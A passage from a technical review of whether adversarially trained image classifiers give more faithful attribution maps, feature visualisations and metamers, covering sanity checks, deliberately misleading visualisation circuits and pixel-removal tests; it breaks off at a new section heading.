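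Srinivas and Fleuret conjectured that adversarial training and score matching have similar effects, but left the proof to others. Srinivas and colleagues later found that robust models' gradients resemble those of a diffusion model, which fits the conjecture because a diffusion model estimates the gradient of a log density. A result from privacy research also fits. In *Adaptive Model Inversion Attacks Generalize a Privacy-Robustness Tradeoff*, Smith, Torp and Breuer (2026) found that the more robust a face classifier was, the more easily an attacker could reconstruct recognisable faces from it.

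If this account is right, a clear single-logit map from a robust model partly reflects what members of the class look like, and some of that information may not influence the prediction. Srinivas and Fleuret recommend not using logit gradients for interpretation, or else using them only with score-matched or gradient-penalised models. Plotting a logit difference is a simpler precaution, and it works on models that are already trained.

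### Outlines that come from the photograph

A map can also look right because it copies structure from the image. An edge detector traces a bird's outline without any training or classifier, and a viewer could easily mistake the result for an explanation. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) made this comparison in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* after finding that some attribution methods produce maps that depend on neither the model nor its training data.

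"Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps" describes two tests of whether a map depends on what a network has learned. The first replaces a trained network's parameters with random values, starting at the output layer and working back towards the input, and compares each new map with the original. The second trains a network on randomly assigned labels, so that it can learn nothing useful about the classes, and compares its maps with those from a network trained on the correct labels. A map that stays the same in either test cannot explain what the original network learned.

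The textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) describes how the maps from three methods changed as the network's parameters were randomized. The plain gradient map changed greatly. SmoothGrad also changed enough to pass the test, though what remained looked like the output of a noisy edge detector. The product of the gradient and the image kept the bird's outline throughout, because the multiplication puts the photograph into the map whatever the network computes. Integrated gradients ends with a similar multiplication, so some of the outline in its maps may also come from the photograph, for both robust and standard models.

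Only two of the methods passed both tests fully, according to *Is Task-Agnostic Explainable AI a Myth?* (2023). Many of the others produced sensible-looking maps of a handwritten zero for a network that was trained on random labels and classified digits no better than chance. Two maps that looked almost identical sometimes differed on a numerical measure. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) applied the parameter test to a newer type of network. Of its two measures of similarity, rank correlation fell more steeply than ordinary correlation when the final classification layer became random. Whether a method passes can therefore depend on how the tester compares the maps.

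It is not clear whether anyone has run either test on adversarially trained classifiers. The parameter test would probably reveal little about plain gradients, because random parameters should produce a different map for a robust network too, and passing is only a minimum requirement for an explanation. The random-label test would be more informative, because it could show whether adversarial training produces clean outlines even when the labels carry no information about the object.

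A quicker check is to plot the gradients of several logits for one photograph. If the maps for "dog" and "cat" show the same outline, that outline may come from a part the logits share, and it doesn't explain why the network chose "dog".

### When the map changes with the seed or the budget

Clear maps are also less useful if an arbitrary training choice can change them. In *Improving Interpretability in Medical Imaging Diagnosis using Adversarial Training*, Margeloiu, Simidjievski and colleagues (2020) trained ResNet18 networks on 2,400 images to tell melanoma from two benign kinds of skin lesion. The standard network's maps were noisy. Robust networks produced sharper maps that mostly highlighted the lesion, though some were noisy or highlighted hairs and dark regions of the image. The researchers compared the maps by eye and counted a map as coherent if it highlighted the object of interest,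 which tests plausibility.

Networks that differed only in the random seed, which set the order of the training images, also gave noticeably different maps of the same lesion. Margeloiu and colleagues do not specify whether these networks were robust or standard, and they attribute the variation to brittle attribution methods. For plain gradients, that explanation is incomplete. Two networks with different gradients must compute different functions, and they may well reach the same diagnosis from different evidence. Alternatively, they may differ only in the part of the logits common to all classes, which changes the maps because they show the gradient of one class score. In that case the networks compute the decision in the same way, and the maps are misleading. Plotting logit differences for each seed would help to tell these cases apart.

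There is clearer evidence that the perturbation budget affects the models, not just their gradient maps. For one lesion, the gradient map of a network trained with an ℓ2 budget of 1 highlighted mainly the hairs, while networks trained with larger budgets highlighted the lesion. Margeloiu and colleagues also tried occlusion, which covers one 50-by-50-pixel patch at a time and records how far the predicted probability falls. This test avoids two weaknesses of the logit gradient, because a term shared by all the logits cannot affect a probability and covering a patch is a large change. The occlusion maps still varied with the budget. Those for a budget of 4.5 highlighted the lesion across several images, but those for 0.5, 1.5, 2.5 and 3.5 were often incoherent. The networks therefore seem to differ in which regions affect their predictions. The patches were too coarse to show whether the network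 trained with a budget of 1 relied on hairs. Digitally removing the hairs and measuring the change in its output would be a better test.

Margeloiu and colleagues propose that each image has its own training budget, usually between 3 and 5, that gives the clearest explanation. This is poor advice for anyone who wants a faithful map. The network trained with a budget of 1 may rely heavily on hairs, even though they are irrelevant to a dermatologist, and moving to a larger budget replaces it with a different network whose map the viewer prefers. Choosing a separate budget for every image would mean explaining each diagnosis with a different model. The best budget also depended on the explanation method. The gradient maps looked clearest at 4 for three of four lesions, whereas Grad-CAM gave its most informative map at 1.5.

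An attribution map can also change while the model and its prediction stay the same. In *Certifiably Robust Interpretation in Deep Learning*, Levine, Singla and Feizi (2019) adversarially trained an MNIST classifier, then looked for small perturbations that would disrupt its attribution map without changing the predicted digit. The robust model's maps were of high quality but scarcely more stable than a standard model's. After the attack, 58.5% of the pixels originally ranked in the top quarter were still there, compared with 57.3% for the standard model and 25% expected for random maps. Since the same network makes the same prediction for two nearly identical images, it is a mistake to treat the gradient at one point as the reason for the decision. A different training method, aimed at the maps themselves, raised the overlap to more than 80%.

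### Training the gradient to look right

Since the gradient is a function of the network's parameters, a developer can train it directly. If people find a gradient convincing only because somebody trained it to look that way, its appearance may say nothing about the rest of the network. Ganz, Kawar and Elad (2022), in *Do Perceptually Aligned Gradients Imply Robustness?*, tried this with a different question in mind: would such training also make a classifier robust? They minimised

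classification loss + λ · sum over classes y of [ 1 − cos(∇f_y(x), target for y) ]

The second term encourages each logit's gradient to point in a chosen direction, regardless of its length. Training uses no perturbed images. Some earlier methods copied gradients from an existing robust classifier, but Ganz and colleagues avoided this because it would have introduced adversarial training indirectly.

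They tried several targets. The simplest points from the training image towards a representative of the class, either a single arbitrary photograph or the average of the class's training images. A more elaborate target uses a diffusion model to find the direction that makes the image more typical of the class, then subtracts the direction that makes it more typical of images in general. On CIFAR-10, a ResNet18 achieved the following accuracies, with attack budgets of 0.5 in ℓ2 and 8/255 in ℓ∞.

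| Training | Clean images | ℓ2 attack | ℓ∞ attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 93.6% | 0% | 0% |
| Gradients towards one photograph per class | 79.5% | 46.6% | 13.5% |
| Gradients towards the class average | 81.4% | 47.3% | 11.2% |
| Gradients from the diffusion model | 78.6% | 55.4% | 24.0% |
| Adversarial training (ℓ2) | 86.8% | 60.8% | 19.6% |

Adding the same function to every logit cannot change the prediction for any image, attacked or not. The rise from 0% to 55% must therefore come from changes in the differences between logits, which determine the prediction. Increasing λ made the gradients look more like the target classes and made the networks more robust.

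But a network could still bring its gradients closer to the targets partly through a term that has no effect on its predictions. If the target gradient is r − x, where r is the average image of a class, then a logit equal to r·x − ½‖x‖² has exactly this gradient. The term −½‖x‖² is the same for every class, so it cancels in the softmax. The diffusion target subtracts a direction common to all classes, which may be one reason it worked better, although it also differs from the simpler targets in other ways.

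Robustness to small perturbations also doesn't establish that a gradient is faithful. One target in the table points towards a single arbitrary photograph, including its background. Ganz and colleagues judged the gradients' appearance by looking at images they had altered to raise the score of a chosen class. Their results show that training for appearance can change how a network decides, but not that its maps identify the evidence for a particular prediction.

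Dembinsky, Lucieri and Dengel (2026), in *Right for the Wrong Reasons?*, measured how the explanations look separately from how the network behaves. They studied explanation-guided learning, in which developers mark the relevant part of each training image and use the markings to steer the network. Each image shows an item of clothing on a photographic background, with an added shortcut that often indicates the label: a coloured square in the corner, a background typical of the class, or a tint over the whole picture. Two of the training objectives act on the network's gradient map, one by penalising attribution outside the clothing and the other by matching the map to the clothing's outline. Two others use the markings to alter the training images. One of these, sufficiency, trains the network on the clothing alone, with everything else replaced by a uniform background.

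Dembinsky and colleagues measured plausibility as the share of attribution that fell on the clothing. They measured robustness, which here means resistance to shortcuts, not to adversarial perturbations, as accuracy after the shortcut was made random. They also compared accuracy on images containing only the clothing with accuracy on images containing only the shortcut. To assess faithfulness, they altered pixels from most to least relevant according to the map, then in the reverse order, and checked how soon the predicted class changed. If the map is faithful, the prediction should change early in the first case and late in the second.

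The objectives that acted on the attribution maps raised the share of attribution on the clothing by up to 14 percentage points on average, but raised accuracy without the shortcut by at most 1.6 points. Altering the training images raised that accuracy by up to 4.8 points but improved plausibility less. Faithfulness followed neither pattern. When the background matched the class in 95% of training images, training for sufficiency made a ResNet18 more accurate and more reliant on the clothing, yet the faithfulness score fell for all six attribution methods tested.

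Combining all four objectives gave a similar result for the coloured square. Accuracy without the shortcut, reliance on the clothing and plausibility all improved, but faithfulness declined. Dembinsky and colleagues suggest that training shifted the maps towards the clothing more than it shifted the network's reliance. Before the intervention, a map that highlighted the square could be highly faithful because the network was using the square.

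Different training objectives may explain why these results seem to conflict with the large change in behaviour that Ganz and colleagues produced by training gradients. Ganz and colleagues gave the gradient of every logit its own target direction, which also influences the differences between logits. The map objectives in the clothing study constrain only where the attribution for the correct class falls. If that attribution is the gradient of one logit, as it is in the study's evaluation, a term added equally to every logit could cancel the part that falls on the background without changing any prediction. Dembinsky and colleagues did not test this explanation, and their networks had no adversarial training.

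## What feature visualisations of robust models show about their internal units

Researchers use feature visualisation to learn what a unit inside a network responds to in general, whereas an attribution map concerns a single photograph. Robust models give far more recognisable visualisations than standard models but, as with their gradients, a recognisable picture may still be a poor guide to how the unit responds to photographs.

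### Activation maximisation and inversion

The usual method, activation maximisation, works on a unit as Simonyan and colleagues' method did on a class score. It starts from noise, a grey image or a photograph, and each round moves the pixels a small step α along the gradient of the unit's activation a:

x(t+1) = x(t) + α · ∇ₓa(x(t))

Feature visualisation can also target groups of units. *Human-aligned Deep Learning* (2025) describes how to visualise a channel, which is one filter applied across the whole image, by summing its activations over all positions. Summing over the channels as well gives a visualisation of a whole layer.

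Inversion starts from the activations that one photograph produces across a layer, often the last layer before the logits. Each logit is a weighted sum of that layer's activations, plus a constant. If R(x) denotes this list of activations, called the representation of x, inversion takes a source image x₁ and a target x₂ and looks for the change δ that minimises

‖R(x₁ + δ) − R(x₂)‖₂

Two images with identical representations must receive identical logits. If the inverted image's representation closely matches the target's, the layer has largely discarded any visible difference between the two images.

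On a standard model, both methods often return something close to the starting image, for the same reason that adversarial examples exist. For example, a unit might compute a weighted sum of the 150,528 numbers in a typical ImageNet input, with weights of 0.01 or −0.01. Shifting every number by 0.01 in the direction of its weight raises the activation by about 15, but hardly anyone would see the change. Gradient ascent easily finds such changes, and the objective does not reward drawing an object.

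Regularisers are terms or steps that favour natural-looking images. A total-variation penalty adds up the squared differences between neighbouring pixels, so it penalises static more than smooth shapes. Shifting, rotating or rescaling the image between optimisation steps removes patterns that activate the unit only in one exact position. *Representation Understanding via Activation Maximization* (2025) also reviews a method that treats the image as a sum of waves. The method fixes the strength of each wave at a level typical of natural images and optimises only the phases, which determine how the waves line up.

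### Visualisations without regularisers

In *Adversarial Robustness as a Prior for Learned Representations*, Engstrom, Tsipras and colleagues (2019) tested whether robust models need this help. They compared standard ResNet50 networks with ones trained against ℓ2 attacks, on ImageNet and on a reduced version with nine animal classes. They ran inversion and activation maximisation with gradient steps alone.

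Inverting the standard network's representation hardly changed how the source image looked, although its representation now nearly matched the target's. Inverting the robust network's representation gave the source image the target's main visible features. The team also limited how far the source image could move. A small move was enough to match the target's representation in the standard network, but the robust network needed a limit much larger than the perturbation budget used in training. Adversarial training had therefore changed the network's behaviour well outside the region it directly constrains.

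Activation maximisation gave a similar contrast. Units in the robust network produced recognisable patterns, such as stripes, and each unit's pattern was the same whether the search began from noise or from a photograph. For two randomly chosen units, the test photographs that activated them most showed the same patterns as their visualisations. Regularisers improved the pictures from a standard VGG16 network, but these remained much harder to interpret than the robust network's unregularised ones.

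Engstrom and colleagues also inverted photographs of objects from classes absent from the training data, and the results still resembled the targets. They take this as evidence that robust representations capture general features. The result also limits what inversion can explain, because the layer evidently keeps information about objects the network has no class for. Recovering something from a layer doesn't establish that the logits depend on it. For example, inverting a photograph of a cat beside its litter box might recover both, whichever determined the label.

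### Where the human expectation enters

Engstrom and colleagues argue against regularisers on the grounds that they mix two sources of information. Smooth outlines in a visualisation may come from the network or from a penalty that somebody chose because people like such outlines. Dropping the penalty removes this ambiguity, and the picture then depends on the network, the starting image and the details of the search.

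Adversarial training introduces an expectation similar to a regulariser's, but earlier, while the network is learning. Engstrom and colleagues call this a "human prior", because training the network to ignore changes that people ignore builds in an assumption about which features it should learn. Unlike a regulariser, which changes only the picture, adversarial training changes the network, so the cleaner picture can accurately reflect a real difference in how the network responds.

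That answers the complaint about added bias for the robust model. It is less helpful for understanding the standard model, whose unregularised visualisations look like static because static does activate its units. A recognisable picture also becomes weaker evidence that a unit detects what a viewer thinks it detects. Training has pushed every unit away from patterns that people cannot see, so we would expect the picture to have visible structure even if the viewer has misread the unit's role.

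### Units with misleading visualisations

Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2023), in *Don't trust your eyes*, built networks whose visualisations have nothing to do with their behaviour on photographs. One design uses a small detector that outputs E = 1 for a natural image and E = 0 for a synthetic one. The detector's task is easy because visualisations look unlike photographs at every step of the search, from the initial noise onwards. Suppose that unit F responds to feathers and unit D to doughnuts, and that both have activations of zero or more. With a very large constant k, the circuit works like this:

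B = ReLU(D − k·E)

C = ReLU(F − k·(1 − E))

A = B + C

For a photograph, B is zero and A equals F, so the new unit A responds to feathers. During visualisation, C is zero and A equals D, so the search produces an image of a doughnut. Geirhos and colleagues used such circuits to shuffle the visualisations of all the output units in Inception-V1, an older standard network. The network's ImageNet accuracy fell only from 69.1% to 68.7%. They could also replace the visualisations with a fixed picture, such as the *Mona Lisa*.

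Their other design needs no detector. Visualisations usually drive activations well beyond the range that photographs produce, so the researchers added units that stay at zero within that range and dominate above it. All 512 channels in one layer of a standard ResNet50 then had nearly identical visualisations, and the network's accuracy did not change.

Both designs also worked on a ResNet50 trained with an ℓ∞ budget of 4/255. The detector had not been trained on a robust model's visualisations, but it distinguished them from photographs with 99.2% accuracy. For the added units, the researchers set the threshold at the 99th percentile of activations on natural images, because the robust network's activations for visualisations and photographs were closer together. For some units, a photograph produced a slightly higher activation than the visualisation. Accuracy fell from 63.9% to 63.8%.

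The narrower gap favours robust models, whose visualisations at least produce activations closer to those of real images. It also means that the search sometimes failed to find a unit's maximum activation. Geirhos and colleagues advise against relying on feature visualisation in audits by outsiders, such as regulators, who did not train the model. Adversarial training does not remove that problem. However, the constructed circuits are deliberate sabotage, and ordinary training might never produce anything like them.

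The team looked for a similar disconnection in an unmodified network by comparing how photographs and visualisations pass through Inception-V1. For ten classes, they measured how well each layer's activations for a visualisation correlated with its activations for a photograph of the same class. They rescaled the result so that 1 is the similarity between two photographs of one class and 0 is the similarity between photographs of different classes. The score stayed near 0 through roughly the first two thirds of the layers and rose only in the last third. In the middle layers, the activations for a visualisation of "cat" were therefore about as similar to those for a photograph of an aeroplane as to those for a photograph of a cat.

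Unfamiliar input alone does not seem to explain this, because photographs of objects outside the ImageNet classes still resembled others of their own kind more closely, except in the last few layers. Geirhos and colleagues acknowledge, however, that visualisations may be even further from the training data than these photographs.

They ran this comparison only on a standard network. A robust network might do better because its gap in activations is narrower, but passing would not be enough to show that its visualisations are faithful. They describe a unit that responds to grass in a dataset where cows always stand on grass. A visualisation of a realistic cow on grass could pass the comparison and still mislead the viewer about whether the unit responds to the cow or the grass. This is a serious problem for anyone who inspects robust units for spurious features.

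### What one maximum leaves open

Even a perfect search would find only the image at which the activation is highest. Geirhos and colleagues examine how well a viewer who knows the images with the highest and lowest activations, and both of those values, can predict the activation for a new image. Guessing halfway between the two values gives an error of at most half the range. They prove that, for neural networks in general, no method of reading the visualisation guarantees a smaller error. The viewer also cannot reliably tell whether the new activation is closer to the maximum or the minimum, because for every unit they read correctly, there is another with exactly the same visualisation that they would read incorrectly.

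The theorem covers the worst case, so units produced by ordinary training may be easier to interpret. Geirhos and colleagues cite experiments by Borowski and colleagues in which people used visualisations to predict, better than chance, which of two photographs strongly activated a unit. Natural example images helped them more than the visualisations. The task was also easier than predicting an ordinary response, because the two photographs came from the extremes of the unit's activation range.

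One exception is relevant to robust models. If the activation never changes by more than L per unit of distance, then

a(x) ≥ a_max − L · ‖x − x_max‖₂

where x_max is the visualisation. Images close to it must also activate the unit. Adversarial robustness tends to go with a smaller L, which is why Geirhos and colleagues repeated their manipulations on a robust network.

Suppose a unit's activation ranges from 0 to 1, and a photograph differs from the visualisation by 0.2 in each of its 150,528 numbers. The distance between them is about 78, so the formula guarantees an activation above one half only if L is below about 0.0064. Adversarial training with an ℓ2 budget of 3, as used for Wang and colleagues' ImageNet model, directly controls the loss only within a distance of 3 from each training photograph. It does not guarantee that L is this small for an internal unit over a distance of 78.

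### Images with matching activations

In *Model metamers reveal divergent invariances between biological and artificial neural networks*, Feather, Leclerc and colleagues (2023) measured how well people recognise images made by inversion. A model metamer is an image that produces nearly the same activations as a given photograph at a chosen stage of a network. The team started from noise and took 24,000 gradient steps to minimise the difference between the two sets of activations, without a regulariser in the main experiments. They kept a metamer only if its activations matched the photograph's much more closely than the activations of random image pairs matched each other, and if the network gave it the same label as the photograph.

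Participants saw each image for 300 milliseconds and chose one of 16 categories, so guessing would be right about 6% of the time. In an earlier laboratory pilot, people recognised about 89% of natural images. Metamers from the early stages of standard networks closely resembled the original photographs and were easy to recognise. For metamers from the last stages, recognition fell almost to chance, although the networks still classified them as they did the photographs.

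Adversarial training made the metamers easier for people to recognise in all five robust vision models that Feather and colleagues first tested. Training on random perturbations of the same size did not have the same effect. In AlexNet, one of the standard networks, adding a smoothness regulariser to the search also made the metamers easier to recognise, but less so than adversarial training did, so smoothing alone does not explain the improvement. People still recognised the robust models' late-stage metamers less well than natural images. The team also notes that offering only 16 categories inflates the scores, since people can often guess correctly from a badly distorted picture.

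More robust models did not reliably have more recognisable metamers. Robustness and recognisability had a correlation of 0.73 across 26 vision models, but most of this came from the difference between adversarially trained models and the rest. Among 25 adversarially trained models, the correlation was 0.31 and not statistically significant. Two modified versions of AlexNet were about equally robust, yet people recognised one version's metamers much more often. Some aspect of adversarial training makes metamers more recognisable, but a model's robust accuracy is a poor guide to how much.

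Feather and colleagues also showed each network's metamers to the other networks, which mostly failed to recognise late-stage metamers from a standard ResNet50 but did better with those from robust versions. The metamers that people recognised tended to be the ones that other networks recognised. They conclude that each standard network ignores some differences between images that other networks do not, and that adversarial training removes some of these peculiarities.

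A metamer's usefulness as an explanation depends on how closely its activations match the photograph's, not on what it looks like. If the match is good, a metamer that looks like noise accurately shows that the late layers of a standard network hardly distinguish noise from a recognisable object. A recognisable metamer from a robust network shows that its layers retain more of what people use to identify the object. As with inversion in general, it does not show which of the retained details determine the label. It also cannot show what a standard network ignores, because adversarial training has removed some of the standard network's peculiarities.

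### Static that robust models classify with confidence

*Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment* also shows how far the class outputs of robust models remain from human categories. Salvatore and colleagues include an image in a class's perceptual manifold only if the network gives that class a probability above 0.9. To collect examples, they start from random noise and raise the class probability by gradient ascent, without a regulariser, until it passes 0.9.

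They then estimate in how many directions the examples vary. If λ₁, λ₂ and so on are the variances along the principal directions, the participation ratio is

(Σλᵢ)² / Σλᵢ²

The participation ratio is 10 when ten directions have equal variance, and further directions with little variance barely raise it. Natural CIFAR-10 photographs of one class have a ratio of about 10, out of a possible 3,072. The most robust networks still averaged about 250. The table below covers four of the study's 18 networks. It relies on the researchers' own judgement of which examples are recognisable, not a test with participants. They found recognisable examples only in a few classes with the lowest ratios.

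| Accuracy under attack | Classes with recognisable examples | Participation ratio |
|---|---|---|
| 0% (standard) | None | About 3,060 on average |
| 43.2% | None | 1,397 to 3,016 |
| 60.0% | Horse, dog | 289 and 307 for these classes |
| 71.1% | Deer, dog, horse | 80, 133 and 140 for these classes |

Robust networks are typically only 60% to 70% confident about the CIFAR-10 test photographs they classify correctly. They can therefore give a higher probability to an image that looks like static than to a real photograph of the class.

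This result is compatible with the recognisable pictures that Engstrom and colleagues obtained, because the searches differ. Engstrom and colleagues kept increasing the activation of an internal unit to produce a strong example. Salvatore and colleagues stopped as soon as the class probability passed 0.9, so their images keep whatever starting noise did not prevent the network from reaching that threshold. Their estimates depend on this sampling method, which does not cover the whole manifold evenly. Still, the result shows that a network can produce a clear visualisation of a class and also confidently assign an enormous number of unrecognisable images to that class.

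*Stretching Beyond the Obvious* (2025) reports a related result for larger photographs, based on 12 output units of a robust ResNet50 and ten reference photographs for each. A gradient-free search found images that differed substantially from a reference photograph but activated the unit just as much, and others that stayed fairly close to the photograph but silenced the unit. A single visualisation does not show that either kind of image exists.

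### Predicting responses to photographs

A more direct test is to show people a unit's visualisation and have them predict its responses to new photographs. *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models* (2023) applied a test of this kind to nine networks and found that neither larger models nor larger datasets made units easier to interpret. Geirhos and colleagues reused its scores for 84 units of Inception-V1 and found that units were somewhat easier to interpret when the gradient changed direction less during the first steps of a visualisation search (a rank correlation of −0.36). This is a tentative reason to expect robust models' units to be easier to interpret, if adversarial training makes them more nearly linear. However, the correlation comes from a single standard network and weakened when the researchers included later steps.

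*Capability ≠ Interpretability* (2026) had participants predict where in a new image a feature would be active and, separately, describe what the feature represented. The features were patterns of activation extracted from six vision transformers, none of which the paper describes as adversarially trained. Across 13,400 responses from 377 people, the four general-purpose models, which included CLIP and DINOv3, were consistently harder to interpret than ordinary supervised models of the same size. Interpretability did not correlate with performance on any benchmark examined.

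The same procedure could compare a robust network with a standard one of the same architecture. To test more than the extremes, it would need to include photographs that activate each unit moderately, because the image that maximises a unit's activation is least informative about those responses. If people predicted the robust units' responses more accurately, that would be evidence that the visualisations describe the units, which judging the pictures alone cannot provide.

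## Pixel-removal and stability tests on robust and standard classifiers

If an attribution map ranks the right pixels as important, changing those pixels should alter the network's output more than changing others. Researchers have used this idea to compare robust and standard classifiers, and have also tested whether maps locate the object and stay the same when the image barely changes. They mostly use these tests to rank attribution methods on a single network. Comparing two networks is harder because robust and standard classifiers differ in confidence and sensitivity, which can change the scores even if the maps are equally good.

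### Whether the map finds the object

The Pointing Game counts a success if the highest-scoring pixel in a map lies inside a box that people have drawn around the object. Weakly supervised localisation is stricter. It draws a box around the pixels above a threshold, then divides the area this box shares with the human-drawn one by the total area the two boxes cover. The map succeeds if the ratio is above 0.5. Two boxes of 100 pixels each that share 60 pixels would fail, because 60/140 is about 0.43.

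Like other comparisons with hand-drawn outlines, both scores measure plausibility, because they assume that the network recognises the image by the annotated object.

Nourelahi, Kotthoff and colleagues (2022), in *How explainable are adversarially-robust CNNs?*, applied these scores to 12 ImageNet networks. Ten of them were standard and adversarially trained versions of five architectures. The other two were ResNet-50 networks that learned from clean and adversarial images together, a method called AdvProp. The team tested nine attribution methods:

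- Three use pixel gradients: the plain gradient, integrated gradients, and SHAP, which estimates a pixel's average contribution over many combinations of present and absent pixels.
- Two, CAM and Grad-CAM, build a coarse map from the channels of a late layer.
- Four, including LIME and RISE, blur or mask parts of the image and record how the score changes.

The main test set had 2,000 photographs, each with one annotated object covering at most half the image. Both networks in each pair classified their photographs correctly. Nourelahi and colleagues left out larger objects because they make the test too easy. On ImageNet as a whole, a fixed blob in the centre of the frame achieves about 52% in weakly supervised localisation.

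Robust networks scored significantly higher on both measures with the three gradient methods, but not with the other six. On a second set of photographs, which included misclassified ones, the standard networks did better with the masking methods. Adversarial training raised ResNet-50's average localisation score across eight methods from 46.1% to 53.3%, but lowered AlexNet's from 43.8% to 41.8%.

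If robust networks gave clearer maps because they relied more on the object, the coarse and masking-based maps should have moved towards it too. These methods may be too crude to show a small shift, but the simpler explanation is that adversarial training mostly makes pixel gradients better at marking the object. The choice of method also matters more than the choice of network. Averaged over the ten standard and adversarially trained networks, Grad-CAM scored 62.3% in localisation and the plain gradient 47.0%. A developer who only wants a map that finds the object can use Grad-CAM on the standard network.

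### Removing and restoring pixels

Deletion and Insertion test whether the pixels a map ranks as important actually affect the network's output. Deletion removes pixels from most to least important according to the map and records the probability of the target class after each step. The score is the area under the resulting curve. If the map ranks the pixels that matter first, the probability falls quickly and the area is small. Insertion starts from a blank image and restores pixels in the same order, so a good map makes the probability rise quickly and gives a large area.

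Nourelahi and colleagues removed or restored 448 pixels at a time, using grey for missing pixels. The two tests gave opposite results for all three groups of attribution methods, with robust networks scoring better than standard ones on Deletion but worse on Insertion. In one example, the CAM maps of a pay phone from a standard and a robust GoogLeNet looked much alike, yet the robust map scored better on Deletion and the standard map scored better on Insertion.

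They trace the contradiction to confidence. A Deletion curve starts at the probability that the network gives the unaltered photograph, which averaged 0.89 for the standard ResNet-50 and 0.56 for the robust one. Suppose that the two maps are equally good, with each curve covering an area equal to 30% of its starting confidence. The Deletion scores are then

0.30 × 0.89 = 0.267 for the standard network

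0.30 × 0.56 = 0.168 for the robust network

and the robust network appears to have the better map. If both Insertion curves cover 80% of the final confidence, the scores are 0.712 and 0.448, and the standard network appears to have the better map.

Across networks, mean confidence and mean Deletion score had a rank correlation of 0.88. Across individual images, the correlation was 0.78. These correlations are not conclusive alone, because confidence is the first point on each Deletion curve and adversarial training might both lower confidence and improve the maps. The contradiction between the Deletion and Insertion results is stronger evidence, since better maps should also raise Insertion scores. The AdvProp results also support the explanation. Those networks had the same confidence as the standard ResNet-50, about 0.9, and their Deletion scores were no better (0.112 and 0.121, against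 0.108).

Nourelahi and colleagues advise against using Deletion or Insertion scores to compare networks that differ in confidence, but their published averages allow a rough correction. A random ranking of pixels should give the same average score on both tests, because both then show the network a random share of the pixels on a grey background. Subtracting the Deletion score from the Insertion score therefore gives a random ranking an average of zero for every network. Dividing the difference by each network's mean confidence then puts the networks on a similar scale.

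| Architecture (standard / robust) | Mean confidence | Deletion | Insertion | (Insertion − Deletion) ÷ confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 0.79 / 0.41 | 0.074 / 0.030 | 0.582 / 0.333 | 0.64 / 0.74 |
| GoogLeNet | 0.78 / 0.49 | 0.073 / 0.051 | 0.632 / 0.428 | 0.72 / 0.77 |
| ResNet-50 | 0.89 / 0.56 | 0.108 / 0.057 | 0.727 / 0.496 | 0.70 / 0.78 |
| DenseNet-161 | 0.90 / 0.66 | 0.135 / 0.054 | 0.780 / 0.579 | 0.72 / 0.80 |
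| MobileNet-v2 | 0.87 / 0.41 | 0.086 / 0.034 | 0.611 / 0.338 | 0.60 / 0.74 |

After this correction, the robust network scores better in all five pairs, which tentatively suggests that its maps rank pixels somewhat better. But the calculation uses averages over images and attribution methods, and dividing by confidence is only approximate because probability does not fall in proportion to what the test removes. A probability near 1 can stay high even when the network loses a lot of evidence.

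### Contradictions within one network

Differences in confidence between networks cannot explain every conflict between Deletion and Insertion. Nielsen and colleagues ranked six attribution methods on each of three CIFAR-10 networks, measuring accuracy instead of probability. On the standard ResNet18, integrated gradients came first under Deletion and last under Insertion, while Grad-CAM came last under Deletion and first under Insertion. Nielsen and colleagues attribute this reversal to the replaced pixels, which create sharp contrasts absent from the training images.

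The two tests can also disagree without any such artefact. For example, a network's output for "bicycle" might be 0.7 if at least one wheel is visible, plus 0.3 if the handlebars are visible. Adding one wheel, then the handlebars, then the other wheel restores the output fastest. But either wheel alone is enough to keep the 0.7, so removing both wheels first reduces the output fastest, and no single ranking of the three parts is best on both tests.

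In *DeepFaith*, Guo, Ding and colleagues (2025) describe ten measures of faithfulness, including Deletion and Insertion, in a common notation. They argue that one map would be optimal on all ten, but their proof relies on a map whose scores, summed over each set of features, correctly rank the sets by the effect of removing them. No such map exists for the bicycle network. Removing either wheel alone changes nothing, so each wheel would need a score of zero, yet removing both has a larger effect than removing the handlebars. Some disagreement between measures may therefore come from redundancy in the features the network uses, which a single score per pixel cannot represent.

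### Adding the map to the image

Nielsen and colleagues propose a test, EvalAttAI, that removes no pixels. It repeatedly adds a small multiple of the attribution map a to the image:

x(s+1) = x(s) + 0.1 · a

Each step changes pixels with large scores most and those with scores near zero hardly at all. The researchers then measure the network's accuracy over many images. They treat a faster fall in accuracy as a sign of a more faithful map, and divide each accuracy curve by the curve for random Gaussian noise, so noise always scores 1. The map has to point in the direction that makes the correct answer less likely, whereas a small step along the gradient of the correct class's score would raise that score.

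Nielsen and colleagues compared a standard ResNet18, a ResNet18 trained on noisy images, and a Bayesian network, which represents its parameters as probability distributions and carries the uncertainty through each layer. The images came from CIFAR-10 and three sets of small medical images showing colon tissue, skin lesions and blood cells. Of the explanation methods, only the plain gradient and SmoothGrad consistently beat random noise. No network had the most faithful maps across all methods and datasets, although the Bayesian network did best with the plain gradient. They conclude that robust networks in general may not be more explainable, even though their maps look more plausible.

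This result is weak evidence about adversarial training, because none of the three networks was trained adversarially. The noise-trained ResNet18 was trained on images with random Gaussian noise at a signal-to-noise ratio of 5 decibels, so the noise had about a third of the image's power. Feather and colleagues found that training on random perturbations did not make metamers more recognisable in the way adversarial training did, so there is little reason to expect the two kinds of training to affect gradients in the same way.

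The procedure would also put an adversarially trained network at a disadvantage. Suppose two linear classifiers both favour the correct class by a margin of 2, but the standard one has a gradient of length 1 and the robust one a gradient of length 0.25. The gradient of a linear classifier describes exactly how its score changes with the input, so both gradient maps are equally faithful. If each map is scaled to length 1 and added in the direction that lowers the correct class's score, the standard classifier's prediction changes after the image has moved a distance of 2, and the robust one's after a distance of 8. With unscaled gradients, the standard classifier's prediction changes after 2 copies of its map are added, and the robust one's after 32. The robust classifier's accuracy would therefore fall much more slowly, and its map would be scored as less faithful.

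Dividing by the curve for random noise corrects this bias only if adversarial training makes the network equally resistant to random noise and targeted changes, but it is designed to resist targeted changes. For the noise-trained ResNet18, the bias may be in the opposite direction, because that network learned to tolerate the kind of noise used as the baseline. Its baseline accuracy should therefore fall less, which makes the fall caused by a real map look steeper. The lack of a trend in EvalAttAI is thus weak evidence against a gain in faithfulness.

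Another limitation, which also applies to standard networks, is that small steps along the map mostly test whether it is a good direction for an attack. The gradient of the loss is the best such direction for a very small step, so the plain gradient's success is unsurprising. Such steps would also not reveal that the gradient omits the litter box in the earlier example.

### Maps that change when the image barely does

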